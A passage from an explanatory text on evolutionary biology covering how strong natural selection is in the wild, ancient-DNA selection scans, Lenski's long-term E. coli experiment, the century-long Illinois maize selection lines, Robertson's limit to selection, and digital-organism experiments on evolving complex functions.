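This process seems to have produced some very strange cell machinery. In a group of single-celled organisms that includes several parasites, many genes in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, are unreadable as they stand. The cell has to insert and delete letters in the RNA copies before it can use them to make ordinary proteins, which other organisms make without this editing. On the neutral account, enzymes that already had other functions happened to be able to edit RNA. Errors that editing could correct then became harmless and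 accumulated until the cell could no longer do without it.

V(D)J recombination may have started in a similar way. A transposon that splits a receptor gene would normally destroy it, but if the transposon reliably cuts itself out in the cells that need the receptor, the damage is small. The split gene could then have spread by drift, before variable receptors had any benefit. Once the gene remains split, the animal depends on the cutting enzyme. No direct evidence supports this origin, and the usual account assumes that some receptor variety was useful from early on.

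Biologists who favour adaptation explain machinery such as RNA editing differently. Harmful mutations may have spread first, for instance because they were next to a beneficial mutation on the same chromosome, or because a temporary change in the environment hid their effects. Selection would then have favoured any mechanism that corrected the damage. Supporters of the neutral theory object that the organism would have been at a serious disadvantage to its relatives until the correction evolved, whereas in their own account the remedy exists before the damage occurs. Both accounts end with the same machinery, so they are difficult to tell apart by studying living species alone.

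A stronger reply is that the neutral process adds parts without making anything work better. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues say the theory best suits features whose added complexity leaves the organism's higher-level traits unchanged. It can explain why a cell uses dozens of proteins for a task that a few could do, but not why a lens focuses light or why a B cell's descendants bind a germ ten times more tightly. They also accept that selection can later refine machinery that drift has built, and think this probably happened with RNA editing. The neutral theory is therefore mainly a reason not to measure what selection has achieved by counting parts.

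## How strong selection is when it is measured

Darwin never measured natural selection in the wild. According to *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues, 2012), most biologists thought it was too weak to observe directly for about a century after *On the Origin of Species*. Field biologists have since measured it thousands of times, and the results depend heavily on whether they measure selection on a trait or on a single gene.

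For a trait, they usually estimate the selection gradient, β. This is the change in relative fitness that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in the trait, with other measured traits held constant. If β is 0.16 for beak depth, a bird whose beak is one standard deviation deeper than average has about 16% higher fitness than an average bird. For a gene, the measure is the selection coefficient, s. If a variant changes a trait by a standard deviations, and affects fitness only through that trait, then

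s ≈ a × β.

A variant that affects human height might add 0.01 standard deviations, less than a millimetre. Even if β for height were 0.16, the variant's s would be only 0.0016.

### Selection on traits in the field

Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection, mostly on body measurements, from 63 field studies of 62 species in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2001). The median selection gradient, ignoring sign, was about 0.16, and some gradients exceeded 0.5. Nilsson and Pelger assumed only 0.01 in their model of eye evolution. With 0.16 in their formula, the eye would take about 23,000 generations instead of 364,000.

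The median is probably too high, because sampling error makes selection look stronger than it is. Suppose researchers mark 100 animals and half survive the winter. The standard error of β is then about 0.1, so even if the trait has no effect on survival, the estimate will on average be about 0.08 away from zero. Most published estimates come from fewer than 200 animals. Researchers are also less likely to publish a study that finds no selection.

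In their 2012 review, Kingsolver and colleagues reanalysed the estimates that came with standard errors, about half of the total. Correcting for sampling error, and for similarities between results from the same study or species, changed the estimated strength of selection considerably. Some patterns remained, including a tendency for selection to favour larger bodies and earlier seasonal timing. They also discuss a scale that measures how fitness changes with a percentage change in the trait. After correction for bias, the median on that scale is 0.28, so a trait 10% larger goes with about 2.8% higher fitness. Some estimates on this scale exceed 1, which would mean stronger selection on the trait than on fitness itself, so they must come from errors in method or statistics.

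Another difficulty is that about 98% of the estimates cover only one component of fitness, such as survival or mating success. Selection through another component may cancel strong selection through the one measured. *Trade‐off between fecundity and survival generates stabilizing selection on gall size* describes an example in galls, the growths that some insects cause on plants and live inside. Selection through fecundity favoured larger galls with a gradient of 0.74, more than four times the average in the 2001 survey. Because of the trade-off with survival, selection overall favoured an intermediate size.

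A trait may also go with high fitness without causing it. A well-fed animal may be both large and fertile, but its offspring won't inherit its meals. The Robertson–Price identity allows for this by giving the response to selection as

R = cov_A(w, z),

the additive genetic covariance between relative fitness w and the trait z. It counts only the part of the association that parents pass on through their genes. The breeder's equation gives the same answer if the trait itself causes the differences in fitness, but it can be badly wrong if food or shelter affects both.

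*The 'algebra of evolution'* applies this identity to body mass in a wild bird population. Heavier birds survived better, with a gradient of 0.108. Separating inherited differences in mass from environmental ones gave a gradient of −0.025 for the inherited part and 0.137 for the environmental part. These estimates are uncertain enough that selection on the inherited part could be the same as selection on mass as a whole. The most likely explanation is still that heavy birds survived because they had lived in good conditions, and that selection did little to make the next generation heavier.

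These problems make 0.16 a poor guide to how fast traits will evolve. But even if half of it is error, the remaining 0.08 is eight times the value that Nilsson and Pelger chose as a pessimistic estimate.

### Reversals from year to year

Strong selection could also produce little change if it kept switching direction. Adam Siepielski and colleagues tested this in 2009 and 2011 with 5,519 estimates from 89 studies that each covered at least two years. Selection seemed to change direction often.

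Sampling error can also make constant selection appear to change direction from year to year. If the true gradient is 0.1 every year and its standard error is also 0.1, about 16% of yearly estimates will have the wrong sign, and estimates from two years will have opposite signs about 27% of the time. Siepielski and colleagues attributed an average of 63% to 92% of the variation to sampling error, depending on the measure of selection. Michael Morrissey and Jarrod Hadfield reanalysed part of the data in 2012. They attributed about 90% of the variation over time to sampling error and concluded that selection is "remarkably constant over time".

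Kingsolver, Siepielski and colleagues thought this conclusion went too far. Morrissey and Hadfield had measured constancy as the share of variation in selection that lies between traits rather than between years. That share was typically above 85%, but it will be high whenever selection differs greatly between traits, even if selection on each trait also varies from year to year. It also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether a researcher records an insect's development time or its speed of development, which give selection estimates of opposite sign.

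The two sides agree, however, on the main point, that there is little evidence of frequent reversals in most populations. Darwin's finches are a well-documented exception. Kingsolver and Diamond (2011), in *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations*, had added up selection over the years of each study and found that reversals hardly reduced the total for most populations. Such studies can't rule out reversals over centuries, since few last long enough.

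### Known cases of selection on one gene

The peppered moth is the classic case of strong selection on a single gene. The dark form was rare around Manchester in 1848 and had almost replaced the light form by the end of the century. In his 1924 paper, Haldane calculated that, at one generation per year, dark moths must have left about 50% more offspring than light ones to spread so fast. After Britain cleaned up its air, the dark form declined. Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths near Cambridge to measure predation by birds, and the dark ones had a daily survival rate about 10% lower than the light ones.

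Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, by adulthood. In many people of European descent, a variant near the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down, keeps the enzyme active in adults. In 2004 Todd Bersaglieri and colleagues used the DNA of living people to estimate that carrying the variant gave an advantage of between 1.4% and 19%. The range is wide because present-day DNA gives only indirect evidence of when and how quickly the variant spread. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) reports strong selection for the variant until about 100 generations ago, after which selection weakened. Other evidence suggests little or no selection on it today.

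Fruit flies can evolve within a year because they go through about ten generations between spring and autumn. In 2014 Alan Bergland and colleagues reported hundreds of variants whose frequencies rose and fell with the seasons in a Pennsylvania orchard. If a variant goes from 40% to 60% in ten generations, its odds grow from 0.67 to 1.5, which requires an s of about 8%. In 2022 Seth Rudman and colleagues followed ten outdoor populations from summer to late autumn and again saw large shifts, which changed direction repeatedly within the season. Some of these variants probably changed in frequency only because they sit near a selected gene on the same chromosome. Seasonal swings cancel over the year, so a researcher who sampled the flies only in spring might calculate an s close to zero.

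### Ten thousand years of human DNA

These cases became famous because selection was strong enough to notice. A search of the whole genome gives a better idea of what is typical. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern ones. Earlier searches of ancient DNA had found far fewer selected regions. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) reported 21.

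Under constant selection, the logarithm of a variant's odds rises in a straight line. Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + s × t + g

to each of 9.7 million variants. Here p is the frequency of the variant, t is time, α is a constant and g stands for migration and drift, which they estimated from how closely all the individuals are related to one another. A variant shows selection if the date when people lived helps to predict its frequency after the equation has allowed for their ancestry.

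They found 479 independent regions of the genome with at least a 99% probability of selection. The median strength was 0.86%, and most values lay between 0.43% and 4.3%. Time in the equation is in units of two generations, because people have two copies of each gene, so the median for a single copy is about 0.43% per generation. At that rate, a variant's odds double every 161 generations, or roughly 4,700 years. A variant that started at 10% would reach about 33% after ten thousand years.

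Even these values overstate the typical strength of selection, because the method can't detect very weak selection. Akbari and colleagues estimated that steady selection explains only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency. The rest comes from drift, migration and fluctuating selection.

The main objection concerns how the researchers decided which results were real. The median of their raw test statistic was 4.75 times the value expected by chance, so the usual threshold would have let through many false results, and they used data from living people to set a stricter one. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect a measurable trait such as blood pressure, until the proportion levelled off at about five times that of random variants. They set the threshold at the point where it levelled off, reasoning that the proportion would keep rising if many of the results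 beyond that point were still false. Simulations without directional selection did not produce this pattern. The geneticist Sasha Gusev told Zimmer (2026), a science writer at the New York Times, that the findings "still require a leap of faith".

Akbari and colleagues also estimate that selection acted on at least 3,800 variants in total, based on a longer list of candidates, half of which they expect to be false. The geneticist Graham Coop told Zimmer that the evidence for these variants is weaker, and that many of them may have spread for other reasons. Colbran and colleagues searched smaller samples with a different method and found 24 regions of the genome with clear evidence of selection in Europe. They attribute the differences between studies mainly to the choice of threshold. Their method detects a variant with s = 2% only about half the time, and they consider it an open question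 how accurately anyone can identify selection below 1%. The median that Akbari and colleagues report is close to 1%.

In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks raises a different problem. The equation assumes a constant s, so it will miss many variants whose advantage changed. One example is a variant of the immune gene TYK2, and people with two copies of it are very susceptible to tuberculosis. Between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago the variant rose from almost nothing to 9%, with s = 2.3%, and since then it has fallen to 3%, with s = −1.9%. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would see a rise of three percentage points in 9,000 years.

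Such changes are probably common over longer periods. If hundreds of variants had kept advantages of this size for tens of thousands of years, many would have reached 100% in some populations and not in others, but geneticists know of only a handful that have. For about a third of the variants, the favoured version is the older one. For another third, the mutation is about ten times as old as steady selection at the measured rate would allow, so selection on both groups must have changed over time.

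### The effects of new mutations

Variants that researchers can follow through time are an unusual sample, because selection removes very harmful mutations before they become common and quickly spreads very beneficial ones through the whole population. In a haploid population of 10,000, a variant with a 50% advantage takes about 45 generations to spread completely, compared with about 1,840 for one with a 1% advantage, so a survey at any one time is much more likely to find the variant with the smaller advantage still spreading.

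The distribution of fitness effects describes how often new mutations have each value of s, before selection acts on them. In viruses, researchers can measure it directly by making mutants and letting them compete with the original. In 2004 Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues did this with 91 mutants of a virus that infects livestock. Up to 40% of random mutations were lethal. Harmful but nonlethal mutations reduced fitness by 19% on average, and the few beneficial ones raised it by about 1%.

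For humans, geneticists infer the distribution from how common different variants are. Adam Boyko and colleagues published such an estimate in 2008 for mutations that change a protein:

| Effect on fitness | Share of new protein-changing mutations |
|---|---|
| Neutral or nearly so (less than 0.01%) | 27–29% |
| Moderately harmful (0.01% to 1%) | 30–42% |
| Very harmful or lethal (more than 1%) | nearly all the rest |

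The first line of the table ends at the drift barrier for a population of 10,000. Selection against new mutations is therefore often strong, but the strongest selection only preserves what already works. New adaptations come mainly from the small fraction of mutations that help, and most of those help only a little.

### Why fossil lineages change so slowly

A trait with a gradient of 0.16 and a heritability of 0.5 should change by 0.08 standard deviations per generation. If the standard deviation of body length is 5% of the average, length should increase by 0.4% per generation, and after 1,000 generations the animals would be more than fifty times as long. Sustained change at this rate doesn't appear in the fossil record, and living populations often don't change as predicted either. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* reports selection for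 larger female salmon, with a gradient of 0.23, in a population whose body size did not evolve as predicted.

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich measured the contrast in 1983, using a unit called the darwin. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.718, in a million years. He compiled 521 rates from sources that covered very different lengths of time. The last column of the table gives his average rates multiplied by his average intervals.

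| Source of the rates | Average interval | Average rate (darwins) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals colonising new places in recent centuries | 170 years | 370 | about 6% |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 8,200 years | 3.7 | about 3% |
| Fossil animals | 3.8 million years | 0.08 | about 36% |

The fossil intervals are more than 20,000 times as long as those for colonising animals, but the total change is only about six times as large. A length growing at 370 darwins for a million years would increase by a factor of about 10^160, so rapid change must stop or reverse.

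The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the pattern is partly an artefact. Researchers rarely report changes too small to notice or compare animals too different for the comparison to make sense. If the changes they study always fall within a moderate range, dividing them by longer times will produce lower rates. This bias could exaggerate the slowdown, but it doesn't explain why species that could have changed enormously in a million years so often stayed recognisable.

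Reversals explain part of the slowdown. A trait that moves 0.1 standard deviations in a random direction each generation will typically end up about 10 standard deviations from its starting point after 10,000 generations, compared with 1,000 if it always moved in the same direction. Random reversals alone still allow too much change over millions of years, because the distance keeps growing with the square root of time.

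Stabilising selection, which favours an intermediate value, can hold a trait within limits. In 2007 Suzanne Estes and Stevan Arnold compared six models with Gingerich's data, over periods from a few generations to ten million. The only model that fitted well across the whole range was one in which the best value for a trait moves but stays within fixed boundaries. A population may then face strong selection in one direction whenever the best value has moved, yet change little in the long run.

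Field studies give this explanation less support than it needs. They measure the curvature of selection with a second coefficient, γ, in the equation

w = 1 + βz + ½γz²,

where z is the number of standard deviations from the average. Selection for an intermediate value requires γ to be negative. In the 2012 review, Kingsolver and colleagues found that positive and negative values were about equally common for most traits, though more than 65% were negative for body size. The test is a weak one because few animals in a normal population are extreme enough to show that extremes do badly, and many published values of γ are only half as large as they should be. Ancient DNA offers another kind of evidence. Colbran and colleagues found that variants affecting women's waist-to-hip ratio have stayed closer to their expected frequencies than drift alone would allow, in populations on several continents.

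Stabilising selection also makes selection on individual genes very weak. Akbari and colleagues point out that s is proportional to a variant's effect on the trait while a population is moving towards a new best value, but to the square of that effect once the population has arrived. A variant with an effect of 0.01 standard deviations then has an s of around 0.0001, which is at the drift barrier for a population of 10,000.

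Genetic constraint is the other leading explanation. One gene often affects several traits, so selection may favour combinations that the available genes can't easily produce. For two traits with genetic variances G₁ and G₂ and genetic covariance C, the response of the first is

R₁ = G₁β₁ + Cβ₂.

Suppose selection favours both larger eggs and more eggs, with gradients of 0.16 each, but genes that increase one usually reduce the other. If the genetic variance in egg size is G₁ = 0.5 and its genetic covariance with egg number is C = −0.4, egg size changes by 0.08 − 0.064 = 0.016 per generation, a fifth of what selection on egg size alone would produce. Genetic variation can also be scarce when selection is strong. In the Soay sheep of Scotland, harsh conditions bring strong selection on birth weight but leave little genetic variation in it. These constraints explain slow change well over tens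 or hundreds of generations, but less convincingly over millions of years, because new mutations can alter the relationships between traits.

"Weak" therefore fairly describes selection on most individual genes that help to build new adaptations, and the net change in most traits over millions of years. Selection on a trait within a generation is often not weak. Nilsson and Pelger's rate of 0.005% per generation is 50 darwins for an animal that breeds once a year, well below Gingerich's average for colonising animals but about 600 times his fossil average. At the fossil average, their whole series of changes would take about 230 million years if only one part of the eye changed at a time. But that average includes long periods when a trait was already close to its best value or kept reversing direction, so it is a poor estimate of how fast an organ can evolve while each further improvement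 is useful.

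## What long selection experiments have produced

In an experiment, unlike in most wild populations, researchers can keep selection going in one direction for decades and measure how much the population changes. Two experiments, one on bacteria and one on maize, have run long enough to test whether the gains stop.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. The experiment has since passed 80,000 generations, according to *Simulating the host niche*. Each population lives in a flask of liquid with a little glucose. Every day the researchers move 1% of the liquid to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. This daily growth takes about 6.6 doublings, each of which counts as a generation, so the experiment covers roughly 2,400 generations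 a year. The researchers don't choose which bacteria to transfer, but those that grow faster make up more of the 1%. The bacteria reproduce without sex, and each population started with almost no genetic variation, so improvement has to come from new mutations.

Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population. Frozen bacteria survive and can compete with their own descendants, which gives a direct measure of progress. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution*, describe the method. The two competitors carry different versions of a marker that has no effect on fitness in this environment but makes their colonies red or white on a special plate. The researchers mix the competitors in a flask, count the colonies of each colour before and after growth, and calculate

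w = ln(growth of evolved type) / ln(growth of ancestor).

If the evolved bacteria multiply 140-fold while the ancestors multiply 60-fold, their relative fitness w is ln 140 / ln 60 = 4.94/4.09, or about 1.21. Because w is a ratio of growth rates, it differs slightly from 1 + s. At w = 1.1, the evolved type gains about 7% on the ancestor each time the ancestor doubles, so s is about 0.07.

The first mutations to take over had large effects by the standards of wild populations, typically raising fitness by around 10%. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes fitness rising in steps during the first 2,000 generations as these mutations spread one after another. Fitness then rose much more slowly. By 50,000 generations, the average population grew about 70% faster than the ancestor when the two competed (a relative fitness of about 1.7).

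### Whether fitness has a ceiling

In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Both allow progress to slow down, but only one has an upper limit. With t as the number of generations, the curve with a ceiling is

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431),

which can never exceed 1.7007. The other is a power law,

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095,

which keeps rising forever. Once t is large, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24.

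| Generations | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted better. Wiser and colleagues also fitted both curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and used them to predict the rest. The power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated it.

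Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on 10,000 generations that had not been used to fit either one. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using a bacterium from generation 40,000 as the common opponent because small differences are easier to measure when competitors are closely matched. All nine populations improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The average gain was 5.1%, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling. Progress did not measurably slow in the second half of this period, but the expected slowdown was too small to detect reliably.

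This is good evidence against a ceiling near 1.7 but weaker evidence that no ceiling exists, because a curve with a much higher limit could look the same over 60,000 generations. Under the power law, fitness also grows extremely slowly. The bacteria will reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or 118 years, and three times after about 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years. Even millions of generations ahead, the power law predicts growth rates that some bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions, so physical limits don't yet rule it out.

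Wiser and colleagues explained the slowdown with two processes. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that a beneficial mutation tends to help a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. The second is competition between beneficial mutations. Without sex, two mutations that arise in different cells can't combine, so one lineage usually drives out the other, and the losing lineage's mutation disappears. A simple model with both processes produces a power law.

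The supply of mutations matters too. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and they were fitter than the other six at all three times tested. Another population had gained many mutations from a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome. It had the lowest fitness of the nine and improved least, although diminishing returns should have left it with the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that such insertions, which usually disrupt genes more than single-letter changes do, may have left it with fewer useful refinements.

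Genome sequences show that evolution slowed less than fitness gains did. In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues published sequences from all 12 populations at 500-generation intervals up to generation 60,000. Beneficial mutations competed for dominance throughout, and in most populations two lineages coexisted for long periods. The genes under selection also changed over time. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) finds these sequences consistent with a theory in which an organism has separate functional parts. The theory predicts that, after an initial phase, the parts all improve at the same rate. The test is indirect because it uses mutations in genes, and nobody has measured how well each part works over such a long period.

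### Growth on citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the 12 populations began to grow on it. None of the others has done so.

Zachary Blount and colleagues used the frozen samples to test whether this was a rare event that could have happened at any time. They restarted evolution from samples from different generations and reported the results in 2008. Some populations evolved growth on citrate again, but only those restarted from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations must therefore have made the change more likely. In 2012 the same group identified the mutation that first let the bacteria grow on citrate when oxygen was present. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off in oxygen. A duplication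 placed a copy of this gene beside a control sequence that is active in oxygen. The bacteria grew poorly on citrate at first, and further mutations improved their growth.

This result gives some support to all three views of how complex organs evolve. The decisive mutation was large and put an existing part to a new use, but it worked only after earlier changes and became valuable only after later ones. It also added a source of food, which a smooth curve fitted to growth on glucose could not have predicted. Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their fitness comparison because its new ability made the usual test unsuitable.

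The importance of the earlier mutations is still in dispute. In 2016 Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and a colleague reported that *E. coli* could evolve growth on citrate within 100 generations when they selected for it directly. Minnich and Hovde's 2025 critique, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, adds that Lenski's starting strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think that all 12 populations would probably have evolved the ability quickly if Lenski had started with K12, another common laboratory strain. If they are right, the long wait is weak evidence of how difficult the change is for *E. coli* in general. It would still show how much the speed of evolution depends on the genes a population starts with and on which traits selection favors.

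### A century of maize

In 1896 the chemist C. G. Hopkins began breeding maize at the University of Illinois for the composition of its kernels. He started four lines from a single variety and selected them for high protein, low protein, high oil and low oil. Each year the breeders analysed kernels from many ears and planted seed from the most extreme ears.

The early response to selection was fast. *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) reported that average protein had risen from 10.92% to 14.26% in the high-protein line and fallen to 8.64% in the low-protein line. Oil in the high-oil line had risen from 4.70% to 7.37%. *Illinois chemical strains* (Leng and Woodworth) gives the figures for generation 50, and *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives rounded figures for generation 100.

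| Line | Start (1896) | Generation 50 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High protein | 10.9% | 19.5% | 32% |
| Low protein | 10.9% | 4.9% | 4% |
| High oil | 4.7% | 15.4% | 20% |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 1.0% | 1% |

The original maize contained roughly 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. If these ranges covered about 95% of the ears, one standard deviation was about one percentage point of protein and half a percentage point of oil. The high-protein line has therefore risen by about 21 of the original standard deviations, and the high-oil line by about 31. Selecting once from the original maize could not have produced gains nearly this large, because in a normal distribution even the best ear in a billion would be only about six standard deviations above average.

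A population can move this far beyond its original range without new mutations, because sex combines useful variants that were scattered among different plants. Suppose 100 genes affect oil equally, and each has a high-oil and a low-oil variant that are equally common. A plant has two copies of each gene, so it carries 100 high-oil variants on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. Almost no plant in the original field has more than 150, but a plant with all 200 is possible and would be 14 standard deviations above the average. With 500 genes, the maximum is about 32 standard deviations above the average.

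Oil content in the maize does seem to depend on many genes. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes crosses between the high-oil and low-oil lines that revealed at least 50 regions of the genome affecting oil. None accounted for more than 2% of the difference between the lines, so selection on most of these genes was fairly weak.

### Where the maize stopped and where it didn't

Dudley (2007) reports in *From Means to QTL* that after more than 100 generations, the low-oil and low-protein lines had reached their limits but the high-oil and high-protein lines had not. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* notes that both low lines responded rapidly when breeders reversed selection at generation 48, so they had not stopped for lack of genetic variation. Oil content can't fall below zero, and differences between kernels with almost no oil are hard to measure. *Understanding and using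 quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein line has reached the minimum protein a seed needs to be viable.

A pause in progress was also a poor sign of a limit. In their report on generation 50, Leng and Woodworth noted that the high-protein line had changed little for a number of generations. Over the next 50 generations it gained more than 12 percentage points, compared with about 8.5 in the first 50. Weather and soil affect protein content and vary from year to year, so some of that difference may not be genetic. In *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize* (1961), Leng also made 12 predictions by extending past trend lines and found at least nine seriously inaccurate. The smooth power law seen in the bacteria is therefore not a general rule about selection.

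### Robertson's limit

Robertson's 1960 result for weakly selected genes also implies a limit on how far selection can move a whole trait, if the population has only its initial genetic variation and gets no new mutations. Everett Dempster derived this limit in 1955, and *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* credits Robertson with confirming it.

A population of effective size N has 2N copies of each gene if its members carry two each. When the next generation forms, two copies drawn at random have a chance of 1/(2N) of coming from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical. Drift therefore removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the genetic variation in each generation. The response to selection is proportional to the variation that remains, so if the first generation gains R₁, the second gains R₁(1 − 1/(2N)), the third gains R₁(1 − 1/(2N))², and so on. The sum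 of this series is

R_total = 2N × R₁.

With an effective population of 20, the total gain is 40 times the first generation's gain. Half of it comes within about 28 generations, or 1.4 times the effective population.

The calculation assumes that the effects of different genes add up and that selection on each gene is too weak to remove much variation by itself. If selection is stronger, the best variants reach 100% sooner, variation runs out faster and the total gain is smaller. For genes whose effects add up, 2N × R₁ is therefore an upper limit on what selection can gain from the original variation, and in a large population it can be far above the actual gain. Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, give a typical example with 200 genes and an effective population of 50 or more, in which selection fixes nearly all the useful variants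 and raises the average by about eight standard deviations. Doubling such a population adds little, because few useful variants were being lost.

These gains require sex when selection is strong. Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, studied populations that have neither sex nor new mutations. If selection is weak compared with drift, the average gain is the same as Robertson's. If selection is strong, the descendants of a single fit individual take over, and the population can never become fitter than that individual. With normally distributed fitness, that individual was typically only two or three standard deviations above the original average, even in simulations where Robertson's formula would predict a gain of hundreds of standard deviations. Lenski's bacteria were not held to this limit because they kept producing new mutations.

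### Why harsher selection can end lower

A breeder who saves only the best plants gets a large gain in the next generation. But those few plants carry only part of the population's genetic variation, and any useful variants they lack are permanently lost. Saving more plants keeps more of those variants for later generations but slows immediate progress.

By Robertson's formula, the best compromise is to save half the plants in each generation, which gives the greatest total gain. If M plants are measured in each generation, a fraction θ is saved, and the saved plants contribute equally, then N is θM. The formula multiplies N by the first generation's gain, which is proportional to the selection intensity i, the number of standard deviations by which the saved plants exceed the average. For a given M, the total gain is therefore proportional to θ × i. In a normal distribution, this product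 equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off for saving plants, and the curve is highest in the middle, where half the plants are saved.

The following table assumes 100 candidates per generation and a heritability of 0.25. Gains are in standard deviations of the trait in the original population.

| Share saved | First generation's gain | Limit on total gain | Generations to reach half the limit |
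|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 8.8 | 14 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 14 | 27 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 20 | 69 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 14 | 111 |

Compared with saving 50% of the plants, saving 10% produces more than twice the gain in the first generation but less than half the final gain. The population under milder selection overtakes the other after a little more than 50 generations. Many breeding programmes end sooner, so a breeder can sensibly choose harsh selection even though it lowers the final level. Selection can also be too mild, since saving 80% gives a slower response and a lower limit than saving 50%.

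The best share to save for breeding also depends on whether the number of measurements is limited per generation or over the whole programme. Saving half is best if the breeder can measure the same number of plants every generation for as long as progress continues. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* considers a breeder who can measure only a fixed total number of individuals over the whole programme. Because milder selection needs more generations, the best share is then about 27% if the population stays the same size, or about 39% if it starts large and shrinks. The maximum gain grows only with the square root of the total, so doubling the gain requires measuring four times as many individuals.

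### Comparing the limit with the maize

Researchers have tested the theory's predictions for the ratio of the gain over 50 generations to the gain in the first. For an effective population of 20, the predicted ratio is about 29. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* reproduces a comparison of the predictions with experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies, which had very different population sizes. The observed gains were about 10–20% below the predictions, probably because selection quickly fixed some variants with large effects. This is a good match, given that the formula includes no information about which genes are involved or how they interact.

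The maize gains over 100 generations are harder to explain by the original variation alone. The high-oil line gained about 0.27 points per generation in its first ten generations and about 15.3 points in all, or some 57 times the early gain per generation. For the high-protein line, the total was about 63 times the early gain per generation. Under Robertson's theory, reaching those totals within 100 generations requires an effective population of roughly 40. The breeders saved only a dozen or two ears per line in most generations, so the real figure may have been lower. The theory also predicts that gains shrink steadily, but the high-protein line's gains did not.

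New mutations are a likely part of the explanation. Hill and Rasbash thought that they had probably affected the Illinois results, and *Models of long-term artificial selection in finite population with recurrent mutation* cites theory and simulations in which they contribute substantially to long-term response. A common estimate is that mutation adds about a thousandth of the original genetic variation per generation. Drift removes 1/(2N) of the existing variation per generation, where N is the effective population size, so the two balance when the remaining variation is 2N/1,000 of the original. With an effective population of 50 this is a tenth, and selection can keep producing about a tenth of its initial response as long as useful mutations keep appearing. Robertson's limit therefore applies only to the response selection can produce from the variation present at the start, and new mutations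 can allow progress beyond it.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

Oil content and growth rate on glucose can both increase in small steps. Many other functions seem to be all or nothing, and it is hard to watch one evolve in living organisms. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reported an experiment on how such functions evolve in digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time.

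The ancestor was a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Each population held up to 3,600 programs and ran for the equivalent of almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. Programs got more computing time, and so copied themselves faster, if they could perform any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The simplest functions doubled a program's computing time, and harder ones multiplied it by four, eight or sixteen. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU takes two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. A program got no extra time for EQU if even one of the 32 bits was wrong. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU used 19 instructions.

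| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with no intermediate rewards failed even though they tested more programs, about 21 million different ones on average, compared with 12 million in the populations where every function earned a reward. But 50 instructions chosen from the 26 available types can make about 10^70 programs, so blind search covers almost none of them. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true chance of evolving EQU in a run of this length could be as high as about 6%, but it is clearly much lower than 46%.

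No single intermediate step was essential. The 360 populations in the second row covered every way of removing one or two of the eight simpler rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each. In the 23 successful populations with all the rewards, the program that gave rise to the first one to perform EQU could already do between four and eight of the simpler functions. The final step took only one or two mutations. In the population studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for the task. Selection had already assembled most of these for other purposes, as 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions.

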